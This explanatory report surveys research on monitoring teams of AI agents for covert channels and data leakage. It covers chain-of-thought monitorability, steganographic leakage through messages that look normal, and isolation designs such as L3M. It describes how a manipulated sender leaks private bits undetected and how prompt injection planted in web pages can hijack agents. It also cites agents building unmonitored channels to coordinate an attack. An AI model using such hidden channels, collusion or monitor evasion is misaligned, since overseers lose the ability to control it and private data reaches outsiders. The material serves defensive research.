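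In a few tests, Astra's reasoning was less informative even when it was long. On one set of health questions, information that the testers had added to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to that information. The argument from depth doesn't rule this out, because information in the prompt can sway a model's answer without any long reasoning.

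Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning that a task required. This supports the argument about long tasks, at least for this model. Astra also has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over how it writes its chain of thought. When asked to follow rules such as using only lowercase letters, it complied in 60.9% of cases with 750 to 1,250 tokens of reasoning, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's tests, recent models still had difficulty following such instructions over tens of thousands of words.

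AISI has seen a similar decline in models from more than one developer. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

OpenAI's results suggest that a monitor watching a team of agents should read their chains of thought as well as their messages, although the tests involved one agent at a time. This can mean much more reading, because the messages in Chu and Shen's largest lookup task were only a tiny fraction of the text the models processed.

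## What reading the messages can certify: the incident-routing test

If an assistant on someone's laptop hands part of a job to an agent in the cloud, a monitor on the connection between them sees only their messages, not their chains of thought. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, ask what such a monitor can conclude about the private data on the laptop.

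In Pandey and colleagues' main example, an agent reads a private incident record and writes a short message, which a fixed program uses to send the case to one of 16 desks. The record also contains details that do not affect the route, such as which office took the report. If an attacker has taken over the agent, or the agent colludes with the receiver, it might convey those details in messages that look normal. This would be a covert channel, a way to pass information without the monitor noticing. They present this as a threat scenario and do not claim that it has happened in a deployed system.

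The monitor is passive, but it knows far more than a real one would. It knows how common each kind of record is, how an honest agent would respond to each record, and exactly how often the suspected agent sends each message. It doesn't know which record prompted any particular message, and because it already has the exact frequencies, collecting more messages would not resolve that uncertainty.

### The same messages with different records behind them

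Suppose half of all records contain a complaint, and the agent uses two wordings equally often. The monitor knows the totals in the table below, but not the four percentages inside it. This is one way to fill them in:

| | Wording A | Wording B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| No complaint | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A coupling is any way of filling in such a table that gives the right row and column totals. If all four cells contain 25%, the wording has nothing to do with the record, and the leakage is zero. With the percentages shown, a reader who sees wording A can be 80% sure that there was a complaint, and the leakage is 0.28 bits. If wording A always goes with a complaint and wording B never does, the leakage is one bit. In all three cases, the monitor sees each wording half the time.

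The mutual information between the record S and the message Z can be written as

I(S;Z) = H(S) + H(Z) − H(S,Z),

where H(S,Z) is the entropy of the whole table. The totals fix the first two terms, so the leakage is largest for the coupling with the lowest entropy. Pandey and colleagues call this largest value G and prove that the leakage can be anything from 0 to G. To show that every value in between is possible, they average the table with no leakage and the table with the most, and gradually shift the weight from one to the other. Each average has the right totals, and the leakage rises continuously from 0 to G.

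The honest agent's leakage also lies in this range, so an agent with the same message statistics may leak more, the same amount, or less. The statistics determine which only if all records are the same or all messages are the same, because G is then zero.

Watching the receiver does not narrow the range, because the receiver bases its actions only on the message. If two senders produce the same messages at the same rates, they also lead to the same actions at the same rates.

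Even calculating G can be difficult. In the example with complaints, the largest possible leakage is a full bit exactly when some group of wordings makes up half of all messages. This is easy to check with two wordings, but with thousands of different frequencies it becomes the classic hard problem of finding numbers that add up to a target. Kovačević, Stanojević and Šenk (2013), in *On the Entropy of Couplings*, showed that finding the coupling with the lowest entropy is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. *Minimum-Entropy Couplings and their Applications* (2019) gives an algorithm that finds a coupling whose entropy is at most one bit above the minimum. That error hardly matters for a record that contains thousands of bits, but it makes the estimate useless if the secret is a single yes or no.

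### Two senders that route every case correctly

A monitor could apply a stricter test by comparing the messages separately for each route. For storage faults, for example, the suspected agent must send the usual messages at their usual frequencies. An agent that passes this test sends the receiver all the information needed for the task, so every measure of routing performance stays the same.

Pandey and colleagues show with a small example that this is still not enough. The 16 routes are equally likely, and each record also contains one private bit, set by a fair coin flip. A message consists of the correct route and one extra symbol, 0 or 1. The honest sender picks the extra symbol at random, while the other sender sets it to the private bit.

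| | Honest sender | Other sender |
|---|---|---|
| Cases routed correctly | 100% | 100% |
| Messages in which the extra symbol is 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Information about the whole record | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| Information about the private bit, given the route | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Both senders reveal the route, which takes log2 16 = 4 bits. One of them also reveals the private bit, and therefore the entire record. For any given route, either sender sends each of the two possible messages half of the time, so even a monitor that receives the true route along with every message can't tell the senders apart.

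The difference can affect how people are treated. Suppose the receiver gives a case a second review whenever the extra symbol is 1. Half of all cases get a second review with either sender. The honest sender makes the choice random, but with the other sender, the reviews go to exactly the records whose private bit is 1. If that bit marked a medical condition, the receiver would treat people differently because of it, even though its review rate stayed at 50%.

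For the general case, let R be the route, N the rest of the record, and G_r the largest leakage that any coupling of N with the honest wording allows within route r. The possible values of the total leakage then run from

I(R;Z) to I(R;Z) + Σ p(r) G_r,

where p(r) is the probability of route r. In the example, G_r is one bit for every route, so the range is 4 to 5 bits and the two senders are at its ends. The task accounts for the lower end, and the monitor can be certain of that part. It knows nothing about the rest beyond the upper limit.

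### When an audit does settle the leakage

Matching statistics determine the total leakage exactly if each route determines the rest of the record, the honest message, or both. The table for each route then has only one row or only one column, so its totals determine every entry.

If both conditions fail for some route, there are at least two versions of the record and two honest wordings. Starting from a table in which the wording is independent of the record, we can move a small amount of probability from "version 1, wording B" to "version 1, wording A", and the same amount from "version 2, wording A" to "version 2, wording B". All the totals stay the same, so the monitor sees no difference. But the leakage has changed, because wording A is now slight evidence for version 1.

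One route is enough to cause this. If the honest agent used a fixed message for 15 of the 16 routes and two equally common wordings for the last, the messages could still reveal up to one sixteenth of a private bit on average.

Agents that write ordinary text about real records rarely meet the condition. The honest agent would have to send the same message for every record with the same route, but real records almost always contain more than the route, and language models can describe the same fault in many ways. Even without randomness in a model's choice of words, its message could still vary with the private details. A canonical interface, a filter that replaces each message with one standard form of its task content, meets this requirement if the routing is free of errors.

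### Many rounds

Over several rounds, the monitor can compare whole transcripts, which makes its test stricter than checking each message alone. Suppose an honest agent picks one of two wordings at random in each of two rounds, while another agent picks at random in the first round and repeats its choice in the second. In each round, both agents use each wording half of the time. But the second agent's messages always match, while the honest agent's match only half of the time, so a monitor that compares the rounds can distinguish the agents.

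If the whole transcript has the same statistics as an honest one, the monitor faces the original problem again, with a sequence of records instead of a single record. When the rounds are independent, watching a thousand of them doesn't help, because the monitor lacks the same information in each round.

The maximum leakage can grow faster than the number of rounds. Suppose each record contains a fair private bit, and honest messages use wording A two thirds of the time and wording B one third. These frequencies don't match the bit's even split, so one message can reveal at most 0.459 bits. In the worst case, wording B appears only when the bit is 1, and wording A leaves the reader 75% sure that it is 0. Two rounds can leak more than twice as much as one. Pandey and colleagues calculate a limit of 1.394 bits for a sender that sees both records before writing, and 1.099 bits for one that must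 send its first message before seeing the second record. Pairs of messages come in more combinations than single messages, so their frequencies can match those of the private bits more closely.

Real rounds are often not independent. If every message concerns the same patient, the same diagnosis influences all of them, so the monitor has to know what honest transcripts look like as a whole. That soon becomes unrealistic, because even with only two possible wordings per round, 20 rounds allow about a million different transcripts.

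The same reasoning applies to a team, although Pandey and colleagues analyse only one sender. If 20 agents each send one message, a monitor that checks the messages one at a time can miss a dependence between them, so some tests look at joint behaviour. To check every combination, the monitor would again need to know about a million frequencies.

### Access to the private record

The monitor lacks a trusted pairing, a reliable record of which private data lay behind each message. Even a little of this information helps a lot. Suppose a monitor must identify which of the two senders in the routing example it faces, with even odds at the start, and learns the true private bit behind one message. If the bit and the extra symbol differ, the sender must be the honest one. If they match, the monitor guesses the other sender. It is right 75% of the time. With ten such pairs, the honest sender's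 bit and extra symbol would match in all ten only once in 1,024 cases, so the monitor would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

If the monitor knows the exact joint frequencies of full records and messages, it can calculate the leakage. In practice, it would have to estimate these frequencies from samples, which is hard for free text because most messages may occur only once. Testing a specific suspicion is easier, for example that a certain phrase appears more often when a record mentions a diagnosis.

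The pairing has to come from a source that the agent can't alter. Ordinary network logs show that a message left the laptop, but not which file the agent had read. A compromised agent that reports this itself may name the wrong file. Software that hands files to the agent could keep a reliable log, and so could a system that stores the agent's full prompts, which contain the record. An auditor could also run the agent on invented records and compare its messages, provided the agent behaves the same way in the test as in real use.

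The first two methods each give the monitor the private data that the system was supposed to protect, which creates the same risks as a shared audit log. Invented records avoid these risks but test the agent only on cases somebody thought of.

Even a complete pairing can miss private communication. Pandey and colleagues prove that if the sender and receiver share a fresh secret key for each message, the joint statistics of records and messages can exactly match those of honest agents while the receiver still learns something private, as with the encrypted bits in the AND task.

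### What earlier work proved about detection

These results build on the theory of steganography, the practice of hiding that a secret message exists. In the standard setting, which Gustavus Simmons described in the 1980s, two prisoners plan an escape through letters that a warden reads. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test of whether a letter is innocent or contains a hidden message.

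How well the warden can do depends on the relative entropy between the two kinds of letters,

D = Σ p(z) log2(p(z)/q(z)),

where p(z) is the probability of letter z if it is innocent and q(z) is its probability if it hides something. If D is zero, the two distributions are equal and the warden can only guess. Otherwise, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the letters with hidden content.

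Small differences add up over many independent letters. Suppose wording A appears in half of innocent letters and 60% of letters with hidden content. D is then 0.029 bits, so the warden learns almost nothing from one letter. But for a fixed rate of false alarms, the chance of missing the hidden content eventually halves with about every 34 additional letters.

*Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a survey that covers hidden messages in digital images, explains that every practical scheme leaves some trace because nobody knows the exact statistics of real images. As a result, the amount someone can hide at a fixed risk of detection grows only like the square root of the amount of material sent. Under this square root law, someone who sends a hundred times as many images can hide only about ten times as much. This limit may be weaker for language models, because a model calculates the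 probabilities of its own words.

Hidden messages can also escape a monitor that has too little computing power to distinguish them from ordinary messages. In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved that such hidden messages are possible if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe these functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

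Cachin warns that a formal guarantee is only as good as its model of innocent messages. Letters made of encrypted random bits would be perfectly secure if innocent letters were also random bits, but no warden would let prisoners send such letters. For AI agents, it is hard to find out what innocent messages look like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that collecting samples of harmless reasoning requires already knowing which samples are harmless. Normal text also differs between models, so one model's statistics may not apply well to another.

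They propose measuring how useful a message is instead. An auditor gives the same message to its intended receiver and to a trusted model of similar ability, which they call a sentinel. If the message raises the receiver's success at a task from 50% to 90% but the sentinel's only from 50% to 60%, the gap of 30 percentage points suggests that the receiver can read something the sentinel cannot. The auditor needs the right answers to score the two. For a programming task, it can run the code, but to test whether a message reveals a private bit, it would need the bit itself. This is again a form of trusted pairing.

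Pandey and colleagues assume that the monitor knows the statistics of honest messages. This makes their negative results stronger, since a monitor that had to guess those statistics could certify even less. Their setting also differs from the prisoners' because the secret is the sender's own data, so even an honest message about an incident may reveal part of the private record, whereas an honest letter has nothing to do with the escape plan.

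### The test with a language model

Pandey and colleagues tested the routing task on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. They invented 64 incident records by combining four kinds of fault, four severity levels and four sets of administrative details. The model had to report the fault and its severity and add a short summary, but leave out the administrative details. They compared its honest messages with those of a manipulated sender in 8,192 test rounds.

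In every round, an outsider could recover one private bit of the record from the manipulated sender's messages. The program that read the messages still sent 98.60% of the cases to the right desk, compared with 98.90% when the sender was honest. A second set of honest messages scored 98.69%, so a difference of this size could easily be chance. Someone who judged the agent only by routing accuracy would have had no reason to suspect it.

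The monitors' scores are AUC ("area under the curve") values. AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen manipulated message a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A monitor that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

| Monitor | Messages per score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Format and length | 1 | 0.504 |
| Character patterns | 1 | 0.490 |
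| How unlikely the text is for the model | 1 | 0.496 |
| Informed monitor | 1 | 0.645 |
| Informed monitor | 16 | 0.972 |
| Monitor that knows the private bit and the code | 16 | 1.000 |

The three generic monitors did no better than guessing. The informed monitor had information about how the manipulation worked and could calculate how likely an honest agent with any of the 64 records was to write each text. When it compared one honest message with one manipulated message, it ranked them correctly in about 65 of 100 pairs. Combining its scores over 16 messages raised this to 97, as we would expect from Cachin's result on repeated letters. Giving the monitor the true route made no difference, because almost every message already contained it.

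A high AUC does not guarantee a useful alarm. At the threshold Pandey and colleagues set beforehand, the informed monitor caught 36 of 64 manipulated batches and wrongly flagged one of 64 honest ones. If one batch in 1,000 came from a manipulated sender, 100,000 batches would produce about 56 correct alarms and 1,560 false ones at these rates. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on a single wrongly flagged batch.

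The informed monitor also benefited from a flaw in the honest model. Despite its instructions, the model mentioned at least one administrative detail in 18.8% of its honest messages, and Pandey and colleagues estimate that these messages revealed about 0.26 bits about the private bit. They prove that the kind of manipulation they tested changes the message statistics in proportion to how strongly honest messages depend on the private bit, provided that bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If that dependence were half as strong, a monitor would need roughly four times as many messages to detect the manipulation. Training honest agents to be more discreet therefore protects privacy in ordinary use but makes this kind of manipulation harder to detect.

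The same theorem also limits better monitors. Pandey and colleagues calculate from the honest messages that no monitor without the private bit could score above about 0.671 on single messages, so a far more capable model would do little better than the informed monitor. The informed monitor scored only 0.540 over 16 messages against a second sender, which kept the honest statistics almost unchanged, and the margin of error included 0.5.

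These numbers come from one small model and one invented task, in which the private bit was evenly balanced for every route. A larger model might follow its instructions better and so give the informed monitor less evidence. The batches of 16 were made up of separate incidents, so the test does not show how detection would work in a conversation where each agent reacts to the other. The manipulation was also deliberate, as in a compromised agent, so the results are not evidence that a language model would leak data this way by itself.

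The theorems allow the sender to follow any rule for turning records into messages, including rules that no existing model could carry out, so the range of possible leakage may be narrower for real agents than the theorems state. In the routing task, however, Pandey and colleagues estimate that a sender whose message statistics exactly match an honest sender's could still reveal at least 0.86 bits of the one private bit. Message statistics alone cannot justify relying on a narrower range, so a monitor would need evidence about how the sender works or control over what it can send.

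## Splitting private data from the outside world

A team can limit what its messages reveal, even if nobody reads them, by giving no agent both the private data and a connection to the outside world. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Amazon that lets people divide a team this way.

Every agent in L3M has a grant, which determines what folders, websites and other resources it may use. The software offers an agent only the tools its grant covers, so an agent without a network grant has no tool for opening a web page. Text that an agent reads can change what it tries to do, but not what its grant allows. Eisenach and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which an attacker has hidden instructions in a web page and the agent follows all of them. The agent can then do anything its grant allows, but nothing else, so if the grant covers both a secret key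 and a public website, the agent can publish the key.

In their example, a project's source code and experiment logs are private, but the work depends on new research. A private agent can read the code but has no network access. A researcher agent can search a few indexes of scientific papers but can't open any of the project's files. The two communicate only by mail inside L3M. The private agent might ask for recent advances in adaptive gradient methods, and the researcher would then look for papers and mail back a summary.

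### How much can leave

Let S be the private code, M everything that the private agent mails to the researcher, E everything that the researcher sends out, and Z the public information. The researcher has no other source of information about the code, so E depends on S only through M. If M always has a length of k bytes, then by the data-processing inequality

I(S;E | Z) ≤ I(S;M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

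The other two steps hold because a message can't reveal more bits than it contains. If the researcher receives a single 100-byte letter, its outgoing traffic reveals at most 800 bits about the code, however many searches it makes. For a program of one megabyte, or 8 million bits, that is one ten-thousandth. But 10,000 such letters could carry the whole program, so the limit has to cover the total size of all letters, not just the size of each one.

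This limit holds even if nobody understands the messages. It also holds if the two agents share a key that is independent of the code, because a key does not increase the number of different messages that fit into k bytes.

The limit applies only to what the private agent sends, and the researcher may send back as much as it likes. We can infer that the private agent can often reveal less by asking for more than it needs. In the lookup task, for example, it could request one code from a manual of 1,024 entries by sending the code's ten-bit position. If it always asked for the whole manual, its letter would reveal nothing about which entry it wanted.

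### The conditions behind the bound

The bound requires that everything the researcher can observe about the private agent is either part of M or impossible to vary. Eisenach and colleagues name the length, timing and number of letters, shared files, and anything else that either agent can observe. In practice, this means that the operator has to deal with at least the following routes:

- Length. A letter that repeats one character says nothing, but if the private agent can choose a length between 1 and 128 bytes, the length itself can carry seven bits.
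- Number. If the private agent may send anywhere from 0 to 15 letters, the number can carry four bits in addition to what the letters contain.
- Timing. If a letter could arrive at any of 1,024 moments that the researcher can tell apart, its timing can carry ten bits. L3M also gives senders a receipt when someone reads their letter, so the researcher can see when the private agent reads a summary.
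- Shared files. The researcher must not be able to see any file that the private agent can change.
- Other agents and people. By default, agents in L3M can write to the agents above them in the team's hierarchy. A manager that hears from the private agent and then instructs the researcher is a second route, and so is a person who copies text from one agent to the other.
- The computer. Two agents on one machine can affect each other's speed. L3M's guarantees do not cover such side channels.

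L3M also trusts the company that provides the language model, which receives the private agent's text whenever the agent calls the model.

The software enforces part of this. The private agent has no network tool, and two agents at the same level can't write to each other unless a grant allows it. But L3M does not yet enforce a limit on the mail, so the current software doesn't guarantee the figure of 8k bits, which assumes a correctly restricted channel.

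Eisenach and colleagues have designed an extension that would count, for each kind of private data, how many bytes of it have reached an agent and how many bytes the agent has sent since. The leak can't exceed the smaller count. If an agent has read 64 private bytes and then sends two requests of 50 bytes each, it has leaked at most 64 bytes.

The design also includes a way to ask that discloses less information. The researcher sends a numbered list of up to 256 options, and the private agent replies with a number. That reply carries at most eight bits, however much private data the agent read to choose it. The researcher has to understand the options without the private agent's help, because any text the private agent contributes to the list counts at its full length.

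L3M already applies the split to a common task, building software in containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. The first step downloads the public components and has no access to the private code. A later step combines the components with the private code and has no network access. If a component is missing, the build fails, because reconnecting at that point could leak private code.

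### A reader with three possible answers

Mail from the researcher creates the opposite risk, because a web page can contain instructions for any agent that reads it. For example, an agent that sorts bug reports has to read pages that anyone can write, so someone could use one to tell it to ignore its task and change the project's main code.

Eisenach and colleagues suggest a quarantined reader. A small program fetches the page and gives it to a new agent that has no project files and no network access. The program asks this agent one question, such as whether the report describes a fault in a certain component. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats anything else, including a crash or a long delay, as "unclear". The sorting agent receives only that word and never sees the page.

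A malicious page can still take over the reader, but the reader has nothing to misuse, and the system discards it after one answer. With three possible answers, the page can pass at most log2 3 (about 1.585) bits to the sorting agent if the answer's timing reveals nothing. A hundred pages can pass at most about 158 bits.

This limits how much a page can influence the sorting agent, but it doesn't ensure that the reader's answer is right. If a page makes the reader answer "no" to a report of a serious fault, that one word is enough to do damage. The protection also disappears if the sorting agent opens the page itself.

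### What restricted tools cost

Restrictions can prevent agents from finishing their work. Eisenach and colleagues measured this on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test in which agents solve technical problems on a computer. All configurations used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task. The restricted version of L3M had no shell for running arbitrary commands and offered only tools whose effects L3M can undo or whose reach the grant limits in advance.

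| Configuration | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, all permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell | 41.7% |
| L3M with restricted tools | 27.0% |
| L3M with restricted tools, unable to add its own | 24.3% |

Eisenach and colleagues conclude that restricted tools can do about two thirds of what the shell can. However, the number of successful attempts fell from 34 to 18, which is closer to half. The last two rows differ by a single task. They attribute the gap between L3M and Claude Code to a lack of tuning, so later versions of L3M may do better.

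The test measures the loss from restricting tools, not from limiting mail. Either restriction can be imposed without the other, and no agent in the test had to protect private code while obtaining outside information through short letters. The loss from a mail limit depends on how many bits the task requires the private side to send, which is a question of communication complexity. If the task needs more than 8k bits in that direction, no protocol can solve it within the limit.

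### One standard message for each route

A limit on message size does not restrict the message's content. Even one byte can hold a yes-or-no fact about a person's health. In the incident-routing task, where normal-looking messages could reveal a private bit, Pandey and colleagues also tested the canonical interface, the filter that puts each message into a standard form.

The receiver in that task is a program that extracts a route from each message and ignores the rest. The filter, which doesn't need access to the private record, uses the same extraction rule and replaces each message with one fixed text for its route, or with "REJECT" if it finds no valid route. The receiver extracts the same route from the fixed text as from the original message, so every decision stays the same, including the wrong ones. Pandey and colleagues confirmed this in 57,344 comparisons.

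With 16 routes and one rejection, there are 17 possible outputs, which could in principle carry 4.09 bits about anything. Requiring the output to be the correct route protects the private bit. If routing never fails, the correct route alone determines the output, so someone who already knows that route learns nothing more from the output. The output can reveal other information only through routing errors.

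Suppose the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for every route, and 10% of cases go to the wrong desk. The leakage is largest if all the errors occur when the bit is 1. Out of 100 cases, the bit is 1 in 50, and ten of those go to the wrong desk. A reader who knows the correct routes can be certain the bit is 1 in those ten cases. In the other 90, the bit is 1 in 40 cases and 0 in 50, so the reader is almost completely unsure. The average leakage is 0.108 bits per case.

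For any error rate ε up to one half, the same calculation gives a maximum of

1 − (1 − ε) H((½ − ε)/(1 − ε)) bits,

where H(p) is again the entropy of a yes-or-no event. This curve starts at 0 when there are no errors and reaches one bit when half of all cases go wrong. It bends upwards, so between those points it lies below the straight line 2ε. The leakage of a balanced bit is therefore at most twice the error rate, and this remains true on average if some routes have more errors than others.

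In the test, the manipulated sender misrouted 115 of 8,192 cases, or 1.40%. The upper bound on the leak, calculated from that error rate, is 0.028 bits. With the filter in place, the outsider's program that had always recovered the private bit was right only 49.95% of the time, and no program could have exceeded 51.40% on these cases.

The bound covers any sender, including one that shares a key with the receiver. A sender can leak more only by making more routing errors, so with a trusted filter, routing accuracy is useful evidence of how much the sender leaks.

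The guarantee weakens when many messages depend on the same private bit, because the errors add up. By the same argument, T messages can leak up to 2εT bits, so at the measured error rate the bound guarantees nothing after 36 messages. The filter also leaves the timing of messages unchanged and removes the short summary that a human at the receiving desk might want. Pandey and colleagues do not offer a similar bound for receivers that need free text.

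### Protocols without room for hidden messages

Cryptographers have designed protocols that give dishonest participants no additional way to communicate, even in tasks far more complicated than routing. *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) starts with card games. Secure multi-party computation lets people play poker over a network without trusting a dealer. But its messages must contain random numbers to keep data secret, and two cheating players could choose those numbers to tell each other their cards.

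They resolve this conflict by completing all the random steps before anyone receives a card. Players can still exchange hidden messages during this preparation, but they have no cards to discuss yet, and nothing could have stopped them from talking before the game. Once the game begins, every message goes to everyone, and for each action a player chooses, the others will accept only one message. The player has to attach a proof that the message is the right one, and this proof can also take only one form. The honest players stop the game if they see anything else.

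During the preparation, the players must also give each other random strings in sealed physical envelopes, and each player's secret key depends on the strings it receives. At least one of these strings comes from an honest player, so a cheater can't tell an accomplice its key beforehand. An accomplice who knew the key could extract hidden information from the proofs.

A player can still communicate through the game itself, for example by making an unusual bet. The protocol guarantees only that it adds no further way to communicate. It works for games that have a finite number of steps and in which everyone sees each action, and it relies on functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Lepinski and colleagues prove that dropping the finite length, the visible actions or the physically private channel leaves some games with no such protocol. They also leave out physical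 signals such as coughing or timing a message.

*Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, shelat and Visconti, 2008) replaces the envelopes with a mediator that relays every message and adds fresh randomness, which removes anything hidden in the sender's random choices. If the mediator is dishonest, the players can collude, but the protocol still protects honest players' data and the correctness of the result. The paper gives protocols for two basic two-party cryptographic tasks.

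*Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, by Alwen, Katz and colleagues, extends this to any computation with any number of parties. Each party sees only a kind of digital sealed envelope in place of the others' messages. A party can still signal by quitting. In the earlier version, it could choose when to quit, which conveys about ten bits in a protocol with 1,000 rounds. In the later version, the others learn only at the end whether anyone quit, which conveys one bit.

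None of this work concerns language models, so we can only infer what it means for teams of AI agents. Its guarantees require a precisely defined computation and no outside contact. An agent writing an explanation in ordinary language can choose from countless acceptable messages, and nobody can prove that only one is right. The canonical interface applies a similar idea to a much simpler task by allowing only one standard message for each route.

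### Lampson's bill

Even a perfectly controlled channel may have to carry something that depends on private data. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gives the example of a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else owns. The program must not pass the data to its owner, but the owner has to receive a bill, and the program could encode some of the data in the amount.

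If the customer would accept any bill from $95.00 to $105.23 as plausible, the bill can take 1,024 values and so carry ten bits. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill could carry "a few bits or tens of bits".

Lampson's solution was to let the customer determine the bill. The owner publishes the prices, the customer calculates the amount, and the program may refuse the job if the amount is wrong, as with an ordinary purchase order. The amount then doesn't depend on any choice the program makes. Lampson called this masking, and wanted to apply it to less obvious channels too, such as a program signaling by varying how heavily it uses the computer. To hide this, the operating system would have to slow the program down or add artificial activity.

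Masking every channel can be resource-intensive. Lampson therefore offered a less demanding alternative for customers who can tolerate some leakage, limiting how much information the remaining channels can carry. L3M's proposed mail budget takes this approach.

### One bit can be enough

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that such a limit may not protect the customer if the program and its owner are capable AI agents. It modifies Lampson's example so that the customer can't calculate the bill and can only check that it looks plausible, which still lets a few bits through.

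Limiting the number of bits an agent can leak doesn't by itself limit the harm. If an ordinary program leaks ten bits of a long financial record, they will probably be a useless fragment, because the program doesn't select the most damaging bits. A strategic agent could use a single bit to tell the owner whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. If both agents already know which fact matters most, they don't have to use any of the channel's capacity to explain what the bit means.

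Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions under which a capacity limit does protect the customer. At least one of them must hold:

- The sender is not strategic, so it won't pick out the most harmful fact.
- The agents don't share enough knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could choose.

The first two are hard to establish for language models. Nobody can fully specify how a trained model will behave, and the experiments on dividing up goals suggest that models can often settle on the same choice without communicating. But the note is a conceptual argument and does not measure how often agents would use a leak this way.

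We can check the third condition with numbers. If the only serious harm would be leaking an entire 8-million-bit program, a limit of 800 bits prevents it. But if the code contains a password or a 256-bit cryptographic key, an 800-bit letter has room for three copies of the key. So L3M's limit, even if enforced, would protect the code as a whole but not every secret in it.

Keeping the channel's capacity just below the entropy is also not enough to prevent harm. Half a bit of information about a balanced yes-or-no fact can let a reader guess it correctly 89% of the time. The fact is protected only if the channel carries almost no information about it, as Schroeder de Witt acknowledges.

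The canonical interface can meet this stricter requirement. Its bound of 0.028 bits applies to every balanced bit in the record, so a strategic sender cannot exceed it by choosing the most harmful one. The bound also holds if the agents have agreed on a code beforehand. Pandey and colleagues' result therefore answers the objection for balanced bits, because it limits what a reader can learn about the bit itself, not just the size of the message.

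Rare facts are much harder to protect, because even a small error rate can leave room for a serious leak. Suppose 1% of records contain a serious diagnosis. Pandey and colleagues' general bound allows for 0.163 bits of information beyond the route, which is more than the 0.08 bits of entropy in whether a given record contains the diagnosis. Among 10,000 cases, a 1.4% error rate produces 140 wrong routes, which could include all 100 patients with the diagnosis. Someone who later learned the correct routes could then narrow the search from 10,000 people to those 140.

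The bound also doesn't cover what the route itself reveals. If a hospital's system sends a case to the cancer department, the receiver learns something sensitive from a correct message. No filter can remove this leak without changing the task, so the system's designer has to decide whether the receiver should know the route at all.

An operator can also reduce the harm by limiting the researcher's network grant in L3M to a few websites. This limits who could receive a leaked fact, although those sites' owners might still misuse it. If the task doesn't need passwords, keys or medical details, the operator can leave them out of the private agent's grant, because an agent can't reveal secrets it has never had access to, even through a high-capacity channel.

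## Looking for hidden communication in behaviour and activations

Limiting what agents may send does not help if they find a route that the operator doesn't know about. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing in isolated environments built unintended, unmonitored channels and used them to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face. Even on a known route, message statistics cannot rule out hidden content. A monitor can look for other evidence, such as an agent acting on facts that should not have reached it, a message that helps its receiver more than other readers, or unusual patterns in the models' internal computations.

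### When an agent knows too much

Of the two agents that approve invoices, one checks the price and the other checks the delivery. Under the operator's fixed schedule, the price agent sends the delivery agent one message before it decides, and nobody sends the price agent anything. The price agent's decision can therefore depend on the price but not on the delivery. Among invoices with a correct price, the agent should approve the same share whether or not the goods arrived. If it approves 90% of those with a complete delivery and 60% of the others, information about the delivery must have reached it by a route outside the schedule.

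*Certifying information flow in multi-agent behaviours* (Akbar, Pusuluk and Müstecaplıoğlu, 2026) works out which joint behaviours a given schedule allows. Its method comes from Bell tests, which physicists use to check whether two distant devices could have produced their results from information they shared beforehand. The work is purely theoretical and involves no language models, so the idea that it could be used to monitor AI teams is an inference.

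In their two-agent example, each agent has one input bit and gives one output bit. Count an output of 0 as +1 and an output of 1 as −1. Let E_A(x,y) be the first agent's average output when the inputs are x and y, E_B(x,y) the second agent's, and E_AB(x,y) the average of the two outputs multiplied together, which measures how often they agree. With four pairs of inputs, there are 12 averages. If only the first agent sends a message, two equalities must hold:

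E_A(0,0) = E_A(0,1) and E_A(1,0) = E_A(1,1).

The other ten averages satisfy no further equalities. If the first agent always outputs the second agent's input, the two sides of each equality are +1 and −1, so the monitor can tell which agent had information it should not have had and which input it came from.

An input reaches an agent if a chain of scheduled messages can carry it there before the agent gives its output. In general, for any group of agents, the average product of their outputs can depend only on inputs that reach at least one of them, so it stays the same when any other input changes. Akbar and colleagues prove that a schedule forces no other equalities.

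A monitor has to estimate the averages from a limited number of runs. With 1,000 independent runs for each of two input pairs, the paper's bound allows the approval rates to differ by up to 11 percentage points by chance, at a 1% error rate. With 100,000 runs each, it allows 1.1 points. Checking many equalities also produces more false alarms unless the monitor uses a stricter threshold. Ten agents with one input bit each and no messages have 1,024 input combinations and 988,504 equalities, so in practice a monitor would have to choose a few suspicious ones to check.

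### Too much information in a permitted message

These equalities cannot show that a message carried more than the schedule allows. Suppose there are three types of connector instead of two. One agent knows which type was ordered and may send one message with two possible values. The other knows which type was delivered and must say whether it matches the order.

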